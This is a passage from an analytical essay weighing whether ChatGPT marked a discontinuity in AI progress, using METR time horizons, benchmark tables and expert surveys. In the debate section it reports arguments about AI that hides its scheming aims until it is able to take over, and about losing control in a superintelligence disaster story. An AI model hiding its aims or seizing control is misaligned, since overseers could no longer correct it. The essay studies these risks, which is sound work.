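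Crossing the threshold determines whether growth runs away, but the speed of that growth depends on how long a generation lasts and how far the factor exceeds one. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, a factor of 1.001 produces the 148-fold increase in five seconds. If a generation lasts a month, the same increase takes more than four hundred years with that factor and about a year with a factor of 1.5. An argument for an abrupt takeoff from self-improvement therefore has to address these two quantities as well as the threshold.

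There can also be warning before a threshold is reached. Suppose an outside source feeds neutrons steadily into a pile of uranium that is still below the critical level, and each neutron leads to *k* new ones on average. Each neutron from the source then starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting the first. The total is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's group, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, used measurements of this rise to predict when the pile would become critical.

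Fermi could do this because he knew from theory what to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Researchers do not know which change in the brains of human ancestors made the difference. It may have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of many things or something nobody has considered. They therefore cannot tell how close a current model is to a similar point. A member of the continuous camp can reply that ordinary measures of AI performance, though cruder than Fermi's, have given useful warning so far.

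The feedback part of the nuclear example may apply to ChatGPT's users, though not to the model, which did not improve itself. If each new user persuades on average slightly more than one other person to try a product, its use grows explosively, and if slightly fewer, interest fades. Somewhat better answers and a much easier sign-up could have pushed a language model past that threshold. This is an inference from how products spread, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares offers it. It fits Christiano's view equally well, since he said that people's discovery of what language models could do went viral.

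### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about language models

The 2025 supplement starts from the fact that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks these systems can complete is growing roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this finding. In a footnote they add that progress looks "rather jumpy" from other points of view, citing AlphaGo's victory and the rise of large language models as examples.

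Their claim about language models concerns the transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all such models use. They write that researchers can plot graphs in which the transformer was not much of an advance over its competitors, but that in practice "AIs got qualitatively more useful". They say much the same of AlphaGo, since researchers could afterwards graph how AI methods had been improving in the background. In 2021 Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo's precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. The two statements are compatible if the first graph shows methods and the second shows results.

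None of this is specifically about ChatGPT. The supplement comes closest when it remarks that modern chatbots use an architecture invented in 2017 "which matured in 2022". According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's introduction lists ChatGPT in 2022 among the breakthroughs through which AI accelerated, along with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, AlphaGo in 2016, GPT-3 in 2020 and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. Its place on the list makes ChatGPT a milestone, but doesn't settle whether the breakthrough was in what the model could do or in how many people used it.

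The claim that a small change to GPT-3.5 released ChatGPT's large effect is therefore an inference from the general argument, and it is hard to identify the small step. If the step was the transformer, five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in that time, so people who followed the field had plenty of notice. If the step was the conversational tuning and the free website, the effect followed at once, but much of the change was in access rather than technology. Yudkowsky pointed to a third candidate in 2021, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, at which many abilities seemed to him to "click" together. That step was not small, since it made the model about a hundred times larger.

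### The last missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar could happen again, with larger consequences. An AI might have most of what it needs for general intelligence but lack one thing, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after its training. Once a company added it, the system might improve so much that it far outperformed its competitors. They suppose that a dozen different factors could play this role, including AI's ability to design better AI.

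Some invented numbers show why the last piece could matter so much. Suppose a job requires five abilities, and an AI's chance of completing it is the product of its reliability at each. If four are at 95 percent and the fifth is at 5 percent, the AI succeeds about 4 percent of the time. Raising the fifth to 95 percent increases its success rate to 77 percent. Someone who watched only completed jobs would have seen almost no progress over the years while developers improved the first four abilities, then a nineteenfold improvement from the fifth.

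ChatGPT can be made to fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 could already write fluently and draw on a great deal of knowledge. To suit the general public, it still needed to answer questions reliably, stay coherent over long conversations, be restrained enough to release, and have a convenient interface. Habryka's argument about RLHF is similar, although it concerns one product's commercial success rather than a threshold in intelligence.

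Developers usually know what is holding their systems back, however, and work hardest on that. This is Christiano's argument about usefulness, and it implies that the weakest ability will seldom stay at 5 percent while the others reach 95. OpenAI's history partly supports this, since the company began tuning its models to follow instructions long before ChatGPT. Convenient public access did lag behind everything else, but more because of caution and doubts about demand than because an idea was missing.

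Size is one candidate for the missing piece, and developers have already tried increasing it several times. The supplement notes that human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and that making a model another three or four times larger might be enough. It also gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 of 1.8 trillion, which is more than a thousandfold growth in about four years. That equals between five and six enlargements by a factor of 3.5. The models improved enormously, but no single enlargement opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by saying that the next step might instead need a new architecture and a decade of research. The history of these enlargements therefore doesn't refute their claim that a threshold exists, but the claim gives almost no indication of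 where the threshold is.

### The objection that measured progress has been continuous

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, thought the book's outlook too binary. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he wrote that the evidence so far shows continuous, though exponential, growth in capabilities. He added that AI's strengths differ from those of humans. A model that matches a person's exam score may do much worse than that person at a related job, so different skills will pass the human level at different times, with no single moment of transition. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier also held that advances had been continuous, and she attributed years of predictable progress to steadily improving algorithms and growing computing power.

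Barak drew a lesson about control from ChatGPT's popularity, rather than the lesson about surprise that the discontinuous reading draws. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers grow AI systems without understanding them. Barak answered that hundreds of millions of people would not use such systems if developers could not shape them into useful products. ChatGPT sometimes gives a wrong answer, but he thinks its makers have more control over it than parents have over a child.

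Measured progress has been less smooth than Barak and Collier suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves with data from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, including METR's. For those three, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A trend that changes slope within a few years is an unreliable guide to the next decade. The data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether the release marked a similar break.

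Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made the general point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that technology trends commonly hold for a few years and then give way to new ones. Moore's Law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted unusually long, which he thought was partly because the industry treated it as a target. With AI, he argued, many separate kinds of improvement would all have to stay on trend until superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

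His other reply is more useful for understanding ChatGPT. Even with a reliable curve, no one can tell where along it a practical ability will appear, and smooth growth in ability need not bring smooth growth in effects. A perfect forecast of test scores for 2022 would not have let anyone predict that millions would start using a chatbot in December. Altman had better information than that and still expected a far smaller response. On this point the episode supports the discontinuous camp, whether or not capability jumped.

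### The objection that gradual progress leaves time to learn

The philosopher Will MacAskill raised a more practical objection. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he called sudden, large leaps in intelligence unlikely and said he saw no good arguments for highly discontinuous progress. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period between current models and vastly superhuman ones, when people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe and would learn more about what the first superintelligent systems would be like.

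MacAskill later clarified that, once AI has fully automated AI research, his best guess is that a single year will bring three to five years' worth of progress, with perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of something much larger. He and Yudkowsky are therefore closer on speed than the labels "gradual" and "abrupt" suggest. Engineers working through such a year would see continuous progress, but it would look abrupt to nearly everyone else, as ChatGPT did.

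Bensinger answered that power can grow gradually and still cross a threshold. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. At some point the army becomes large enough to overthrow the ruler, and tests of the general's loyalty before that point may be poor evidence of how he will act after it. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two periods "before" and "after". For them, the threshold is the point after which people may no longer survive their mistakes.

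Max Harms, another defender of the book, made the same case against Collier, who had written that continuous progress would give humanity more than one shot at making superintelligence safe. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms agreed that experience with weaker systems would help and that going slowly was good. But he argued that learning from failures with a weak AI is practice on an easier problem and does not give anyone a second attempt at the hard one. He also denied that the book depends on a fast takeoff, since the AI in its disaster story cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Collier later explained in a comment under the piece that she had not meant to claim that gradual progress guarantees safety. She agreed that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She objected that the book had set out to defend the much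 stronger claim that current methods are certain to fail, and that its argument for this was flawed.

Barak accepted that AI could eventually become capable of causing a catastrophe, but he doubted that it could get there without a series of growing failures that people would notice. He pictured a long sequence of models, each deployed with a little more independence than the last, which would give humanity many chances, though it might conceivably miss them all. One participant in the discussion replied by distinguishing two levels of capability. Above the lower level, an AI is clever enough to hide its aims, and above the higher one it can take over. If the levels are far apart, researchers can study only AIs that are too inept to hide their scheming, and must hope that their methods still work on AIs that can take over.

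Yudkowsky and Soares write that thresholds matter little to their thesis, because they expect disaster from superintelligence whether it comes quickly or slowly. In their view, thresholds only make it more urgent to act early. They could accept Christiano's whole account of ChatGPT, in which capability grew steadily and recognition came suddenly, without changing their book's conclusion.

### Whether the discontinuous view can be tested

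Barak found this flexibility troubling and called the book's way of thinking "anti empirical". Any encouraging result from current systems comes from before the threshold, so the book's defenders can always say that it will not carry over. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who took part in a related debate, made a similar complaint, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* He said his opponents kept switching between claiming that something was true and claiming that it would be true even if capabilities grew gradually. Applied to ChatGPT, the charge is that proponents of the discontinuous view would have taken a sudden leap in capability as confirmation but would not have counted a smooth curve as evidence against it, so neither outcome can support their view.

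The continuous camp is open to the same charge. After almost any surprise, researchers can find some quantity that was rising smoothly beforehand. Bensinger objected that finding such a trend in hindsight is much less useful than knowing which of today's trends will last. Either side can avoid the problem only by saying before the event which measure it will use and how large a jump it expects.

Barak asked whether any evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One participant said either of two things would shift theirs substantially, though probably not change their final verdict: models that almost never fail tests of safe behaviour within their abilities, or a complete human understanding of how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. Both would test whether people can control AI, not whether its abilities or effects arrive in jumps.

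Yudkowsky's claim about precursors can be checked more directly, at least by number of users. GPT-3 had one million subscribed users, about 1 percent of ChatGPT's estimated 100 million active users and well under the 10 percent that Yudkowsky said one should not take for granted. If GPT-3 had attracted 20 million people before ChatGPT appeared, the comparison would have counted against him. But subscribed and active users are different measures, and GPT-3's count was low partly because OpenAI restricted chatbots. GPT-3 also lacked two years of improvements to the underlying model, and whether it had anything like 95 percent of ChatGPT's technology depends on how much those improvements mattered.

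## Whether capability itself jumped

Test scores partly measure how much language models improved between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They show no jump at ChatGPT and a larger improvement at GPT-4, released fifteen weeks later. But they don't measure conversational ability well, and most people used ChatGPT for conversation.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. The researchers choose a metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, and collect its history. For each new record, they estimate the past rate of progress, usually as a straight line or as exponential growth. They then calculate how many years of progress at that rate the record represents and subtract the years since the previous record.

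Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year and then gains 25 points in one year. The gain exceeds the trend by 15 points, or 1.5 years of progress at the earlier rate. In a far more extreme example from AI Impacts, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

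AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years, so the 1.5 years in the first example would not count. It calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It requires at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher also judges that the trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

AI Impacts subtracts the time that has passed when it measures a discontinuity. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, AI Impacts records no discontinuity, because the technology has only caught up with its trend. Similarly, someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and no other language model until ChatGPT would have seen more than two years of progress at once. ChatGPT would have felt like a leap to them even if it was exactly as good as the trend predicted.

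Sudden jumps of ten years' progress are hard to find in AI, even among advances that changed a field. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 technological trends, most of them chosen because a jump seemed likely, and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. The ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet did not produce one in image recognition either, compared with the previous two years of competition results, although Yudkowsky and Soares count it among AI's breakthroughs.

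### What each change added to test scores

OpenAI made three changes between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It improved pretraining, the training on text that produces a base model. It tuned models to follow instructions, first by imitation and later with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Finally, it tuned a model for conversation and released it on a free website.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models from before and after most of these changes. Its 21 datasets covered nine kinds of language task, such as picking out the names in a text or judging whether one statement follows from another. The table shows the results on 331 sentences about laptops, where the model had to identify the writer's opinion of a particular feature. The last column shows the results after the researchers altered the sentences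 to reverse that opinion.

| Model | How OpenAI made it | Correct with no worked examples | Correct with three worked examples | Correct on altered sentences, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3, tuned by imitation | 85% | 83% | 54% |
| code-davinci-002 | New base model for the GPT-3.5 series | 93% | 97% | 59% |
| text-davinci-002 | New base model, tuned by imitation | 86% | 85% | 57% |
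| text-davinci-003 | The same, with RLHF added | 84% | 86% | 47% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Tuned for chat | 86% | 90% | 50% |

Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 shows the effect of pretraining most clearly, because OpenAI tuned both in the same way but started from different base models. Text-davinci-002 is only one to three points ahead here, but Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-001 the weakest of the tuned models on most of the nine tasks. So better pretraining improved the models, as Christiano had said, though by amounts that varied widely between tasks.

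The researchers found that instruction tuning made text-davinci-002 more accurate than its base model on only two tasks, matching sentences by meaning and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the rest, it was about as good or worse. text-davinci-003, which added RLHF, scored about the same as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and slightly lower on two. They concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's but gives the model little new knowledge.

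Tuning for chat, the last change, also made little difference. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo matched text-davinci-003 on most tasks and did worse on three, including reading comprehension. The researchers suspected that it was a smaller model, which would fit its much lower price.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with 331 sentences, chance alone can move a score by about four points either way. Ye and colleagues ran code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples from each dataset, which raises the margin to about five points. Most of the gaps between the tuned models on the unaltered sentences are smaller than that, so the results would have shown a dramatic improvement from RLHF but not a modest one.

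Tuning made a much larger difference to whether a model answered at all. Ye and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 did well on many datasets when prompts ended with the word "Answer". Without that word, it gave hardly any gradable answers on most of the datasets they tried. A tuned model doesn't need this cue. Tuning therefore made the model usable for newcomers typing ordinary requests, but a researcher who always supplied the cue would have recorded only a small gain. This improvement also came well before ChatGPT, since OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers in January 2022.

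The model that Ye and colleagues call ChatGPT is gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI offered to developers in March 2023. It may have differed from the model on the website in November 2022. One forum user gave text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo the same two puzzles about cause and effect. All three got the first wrong and the second right, but another user had found that ChatGPT handled such questions well. Two puzzles are far too few to show that the website's model was better, but the published scores don't rule that out.

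Multi-step reasoning is another possible exception. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (2023), a collection of difficult reasoning tests, described complex reasoning as the likely difference between strong and weak language models. It found that Meta's LLaMA-65B performed close to code-davinci-002, and predicted that RLHF and similar work could bring it close to gpt-3.5-turbo. That implies the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, reasoned better than the base model, code-davinci-002, so tuning may have added more to reasoning than to the simpler language tasks.

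People's preferences changed more than accuracy did, as OpenAI had found when its raters preferred a small tuned model to the full GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gave Anthropic's models ratings like those of chess players, based on which answers paid workers chose. Those ratings cover Anthropic's own models, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT was ahead of a trend.

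### METR's time horizons

METR has the longest useful record, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and gave the tasks to the models.

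They assume that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half, so the model has a 50 percent chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit each model's results.

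*AI Doubling Rate*, an online course page, reproduces METR's early time-horizon figures. The table applies AI Impacts' method to them, assuming exponential growth. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the horizon doubled about every 248 days. At that rate, it would have reached 56 seconds by GPT-3.5, 656 days later.

| Model | Release date used | Time horizon | Expected from earlier models | Departure from trend |
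|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 56 seconds | About 5 months behind |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 87 seconds | About 18 months ahead |

On this measure, GPT-3.5 was slightly behind schedule and GPT-4 was well ahead. GPT-3.5 could handle tasks four times as long as GPT-3 could, but it came almost two years later. At METR's average pace from 2019 to 2025, when task length doubled every 207 days, GPT-4's lead shrinks to about ten months and GPT-3.5 is nearly eight months behind.

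These figures are least reliable around 2022 because the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models were no longer available. Kwa and colleagues instead tested later models that OpenAI described as equivalent and assigned them the original release dates. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives 36 seconds as the task length of "the original ChatGPT model", but the model METR tested was a stand-in for earlier GPT-3.5 models that were not built for chat.

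METR's tasks also have a gap in length. The short ones, written to suit GPT-2 and GPT-3, take people up to about 15 seconds, while most of the longer ones take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon falls in this gap. Success rates drop abruptly between the two sets, which differ in kind as well as length. The short tasks are single steps, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password, but the longer ones require a model to run commands and react to the results. GPT-3 scored zero on all the longer tasks and struggled even to write commands in the required format. Part of GPT-4's apparent leap could therefore come from the switch between two kinds of task.

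Even GPT-4's figure is uncertain. METR (2026) changed some tasks and added others, and its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, with a range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. That reduces GPT-4's lead over the earlier trend from about 18 months to about 12, or to about one month at the bottom of the range. METR did not retest GPT-3.5, so the new figure for GPT-4 and the old one for GPT-3.5 come from different sets of tasks.

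Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single point on it, because unusually hard or easy tasks would shift the estimates for all models together. Their data make it reasonable to conclude that GPT-3.5 did not leap ahead, since no plausible correction would turn its estimate of 36 seconds into several hours. The claim that GPT-4 was a full year ahead is much less certain.

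None of this approaches ten years. With the horizon doubling every 248 days, GPT-3.5 would have needed to complete tasks that take a person about 420 hours, or two and a half months of full-time work, to be ten years ahead of the trend in March 2022. AI Impacts chose its ten-year threshold for technologies such as ships and bridges, whose records go back a century or more. The record for language models is so short that a jump of even one or two years would be remarkable, but GPT-3.5 did not jump that far.

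### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is another way to compare models over time. It combines results from many tests, using the whole pattern of scores to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests, and it reduces the influence of any single test that has become too easy.

The index's scores have sizeable margins of error, even for well-studied models. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146, with a range of roughly 144 to 149. The range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is about 13 points wide. Epoch's trend analysis also starts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts' method requires a trend from before the event, so these data cannot show whether the GPT-3.5 series was ahead of the trend.

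### How the choice of measure can decide the answer

In AI Impacts' historical cases, the same invention often looks far ahead of the trend on one measure and ordinary on another. AI Impacts estimated that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the past trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in size if earlier ships grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth rate was already rising.

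For ChatGPT, the number of users is the measure most likely to show a discontinuity, but it is easy to misuse because any new product goes from zero users to some, a jump that would take infinitely many years at the previous rate. AI Impacts excludes such first steps and recommends using a broader measure that already had a history. The number of people using any language model is one such measure, and ChatGPT probably pushed it well above trend. But a free website can cause such a jump without any change in the language model, as the toy model of access showed.

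Accuracy on a fixed test has the opposite fault. It can miss changes that matter a great deal to a business. Gwern made this point when discussing provoked misbehaviour, writing that text-davinci-003's small lead over text-davinci-002 in accuracy "may tell you little about how profitable" each would be.

A test can miss a large difference in how often two chatbots give scandalous answers. Suppose one does so once in 1,000 replies and the other once in 100,000. On a test with 1,000 questions, the first would fail about once and the second probably not at all, so their scores would differ by about 0.1 percentage points. But if a million people each sent ten messages in the first week, the first chatbot would give about 10,000 scandalous answers and the second about 100, and a company might release the second but withdraw the first.

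Gwern's argument does not establish that RLHF made such a difference. On the altered sentences about laptops, text-davinci-003 got 47 percent right and text-davinci-002 got 57 percent. This was a mild test of robustness, and it hardly refutes Gwern, because reversing the opinion in a product review is very different from provoking a chatbot into abuse. But people who say that RLHF made ChatGPT safe enough to release need evidence about rare and serious failures, which average accuracy does not provide.

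METR's time horizons also depend on the success rate required and the kind of task tested. When Kwa and colleagues required an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent, horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same pace. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR reports much larger differences between kinds of work, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about 0.6 times a year, compared with about 1.8 times for METR's software tasks. METR's tasks do not include holding a pleasant and coherent conversation, which was probably what most of ChatGPT's first users cared about.

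Each camp can therefore find a measure that supports its view. Habryka could choose the share of plain requests that get a usable answer, where tuning made a large difference, and Christiano could choose accuracy or time horizons, where it made little or none. Christiano's measures are better for judging whether capability jumped, because they test what a model can do when someone uses it competently, but they are worse for predicting when the public will notice.

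### Later advances by the same yardstick

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, caused far less public excitement than ChatGPT but did rise above METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. A model would land that far above the long-run trend by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time. The departure was small, though, as CivAI calculates that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached their horizons one to three months earlier than METR's trend predicted.

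The change shows up more in the pace of progress than in any one model. On METR's revised tasks, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster pace, one year brings about as much progress as a year and a half on the longer trend. METR warns that part of the change comes from its new selection of tasks, since the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old ones. AI Impacts distinguishes a change of pace from a jump. After the printing press, for example, book production in western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Such a change can eventually matter more than a discontinuity, even if no single release stands out.

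Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is closer to a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that it was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding such flaws was unclear. METR cannot say with confidence how far ahead the model was on general software work. When METR added an early version to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

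On the available measurements, ChatGPT departed less from trend than the reasoning models or Mythos Preview did. METR's figures put the GPT-3.5 series a few months behind the earlier trend, whereas the reasoning models were a few months ahead and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead at exploiting flaws. Months on different measures aren't equivalent, so the exact order of the later advances is uncertain.

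METR never tested the model that OpenAI released as ChatGPT, and conversational tuning may have improved that model in ways the stand-in does not reflect. But to be seven months ahead of the earlier trend at release, ChatGPT would have needed a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. That is METR's current estimate for GPT-4, which was clearly more capable.

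## How far informed observers had misjudged the models

ChatGPT did not jump ahead of earlier models on the available tests, so the continuous camp has to explain the excitement by what people had believed beforehand. It points to the perception gap that Christiano described, which varied in size from group to group. Some people who had used GPT-3 learned little from ChatGPT and others learned a great deal. OpenAI's staff knew what the model could do but expected far fewer people to want it than did.

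### The public and the forecasters

Evidence about what the general public believed in 2022 is thin. Kahn wrote in January 2023 that AI had improved a lot of software over the past decade without exciting many people outside the technology industry. Most people outside the industry probably had no firm opinion about language models that ChatGPT could have proved wrong. Regular measurement came later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey in which experts and members of the public put numbers on their beliefs about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The claim that the public misjudged the models in 2022 is an inference from the rush to try ChatGPT, which easier access may partly explain.

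People who forecast AI progress left a better record. In December 2022, members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on risks from AI, discussed online whether ChatGPT had changed their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI will match humans across the board, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, thought that GPT-3 could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did, especially after InstructGPT, though it had taken more deliberate prompting. Another participant had already seen other language models and hardly changed their estimate, but said that ChatGPT made short timelines feel much more real. A third kept the same date for AGI but expected narrower systems to disrupt society sooner, starting with homework and exams.

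Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI progress, learned much more from ChatGPT. He had tried the original GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and, for a few days at most, text-davinci-003. When he prompted GPT-3 to hold a conversation, the replies were often incoherent or superficial, almost like those of BlenderBot, a much weaker chatbot from Meta. After using ChatGPT, he decided that he had underestimated how well the model could perform with the right prompt or further training. He called this "a stronger update than almost anything else" he had seen from a language model.

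Wildeford and Barnett could both be right. GPT-3 may already have had the abilities for someone who knew how to prompt it, which Barnett said he had never been very good at. But part of what he noticed may have been new, because his earlier impressions came mostly from models that OpenAI had not trained with human feedback or on conversations. ChatGPT also convinced him only that the model's capability was towards the upper end of the range he had already considered possible, so his error was limited.

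Timelines are a crude measure of what people learned from ChatGPT. One participant in Barnett's discussion already expected AGI between about 2032 and 2042 and kept that estimate, but still became more worried. This person took ChatGPT as a sign that a tuned model with a longer memory might soon be good enough to generate its own training data without a better algorithm.

### OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI's staff had used the models more than anyone else, but they underestimated how many people would want ChatGPT. Some of them bet on how many people would try it in the first week, according to a report Willison quotes. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people tried it. Many employees who had not worked on the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice that the company had launched it.

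In March 2023, MIT Technology Review published *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in which four of the people who built the chatbot discussed their expectations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expected it to gain a following but not to reach the mainstream. Liam Fedus had thought it was unlikely to succeed because so many earlier attempts at a general chatbot had failed. Jan Leike said that the team still did not understand what was driving its popularity. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team was surprised because people who work on these models all the time "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

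None of them said the model was more capable than they had expected. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to access and use. They had misjudged demand, by roughly a factor of ten both in the betting pool and in Altman's recollection of what he had expected. Popularity is hard to predict for any new product, though, so the mistake may have had little to do with AI in particular.

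The accounts differ on how much warning OpenAI had. Fedus and Schulman recalled that early testers liked the chatbot, and Fedus said this gave the team some confidence. Kahn reported that Brockman, by contrast, remembered testers being puzzled. Brockman may have been recalling a different group or stage of testing, or some of the staff may have remembered the tests more favorably after ChatGPT succeeded.

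Knowing the model well helped OpenAI's staff foresee its faults but not how the public would react to them. They held ChatGPT to the same standard as earlier models, and Agarwal said they did not see it as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use. They knew people could trick the model into misbehaving, so they were not surprised when it happened. But Schulman underestimated how much the public would care about the chatbot's politics, and he thought OpenAI could have made better choices when it collected the training data.

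### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers a few months before ChatGPT came out and again the following year. The first survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses. The second survey closed on 24 October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses to it from researchers at six conferences and journals, including NeurIPS and ICML.

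Both surveys asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. A separate question asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both surveys also asked about the same 32 narrower tasks.

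| Question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| 50% chance of each of 32 tasks, on average | – | – | 1 year earlier |

The 13-year change stands out because the same forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The larger sample does not seem to explain it, since respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much like the rest in 2023. The wording of the question made a big difference, but both surveys combined the same two versions. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Even 34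 years is less than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years.

The change does not show that the perception gap closed, because too much else happened between the two surveys. Google released its chatbot Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Anthropic released two versions of Claude, and public letters warned about the dangers of AI. Most importantly, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was well ahead of METR's earlier trend. Researchers who moved their forecast date after seeing GPT-4 were responding at least partly to a better model. To separate the effect of ChatGPT, AI Impacts would have needed a survey in the fifteen weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

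The answers about narrower tasks are another reason for caution. If researchers had discovered that existing models were far better than they had thought, their forecasts for practical tasks should have changed a lot. The forecasts moved by a year on average, and the expected dates for 11 of the 32 tasks became later. Respondents also put the full automation of labour about 70 years after high-level machine intelligence, although the two are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size because the answers are so sensitive to wording.

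### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

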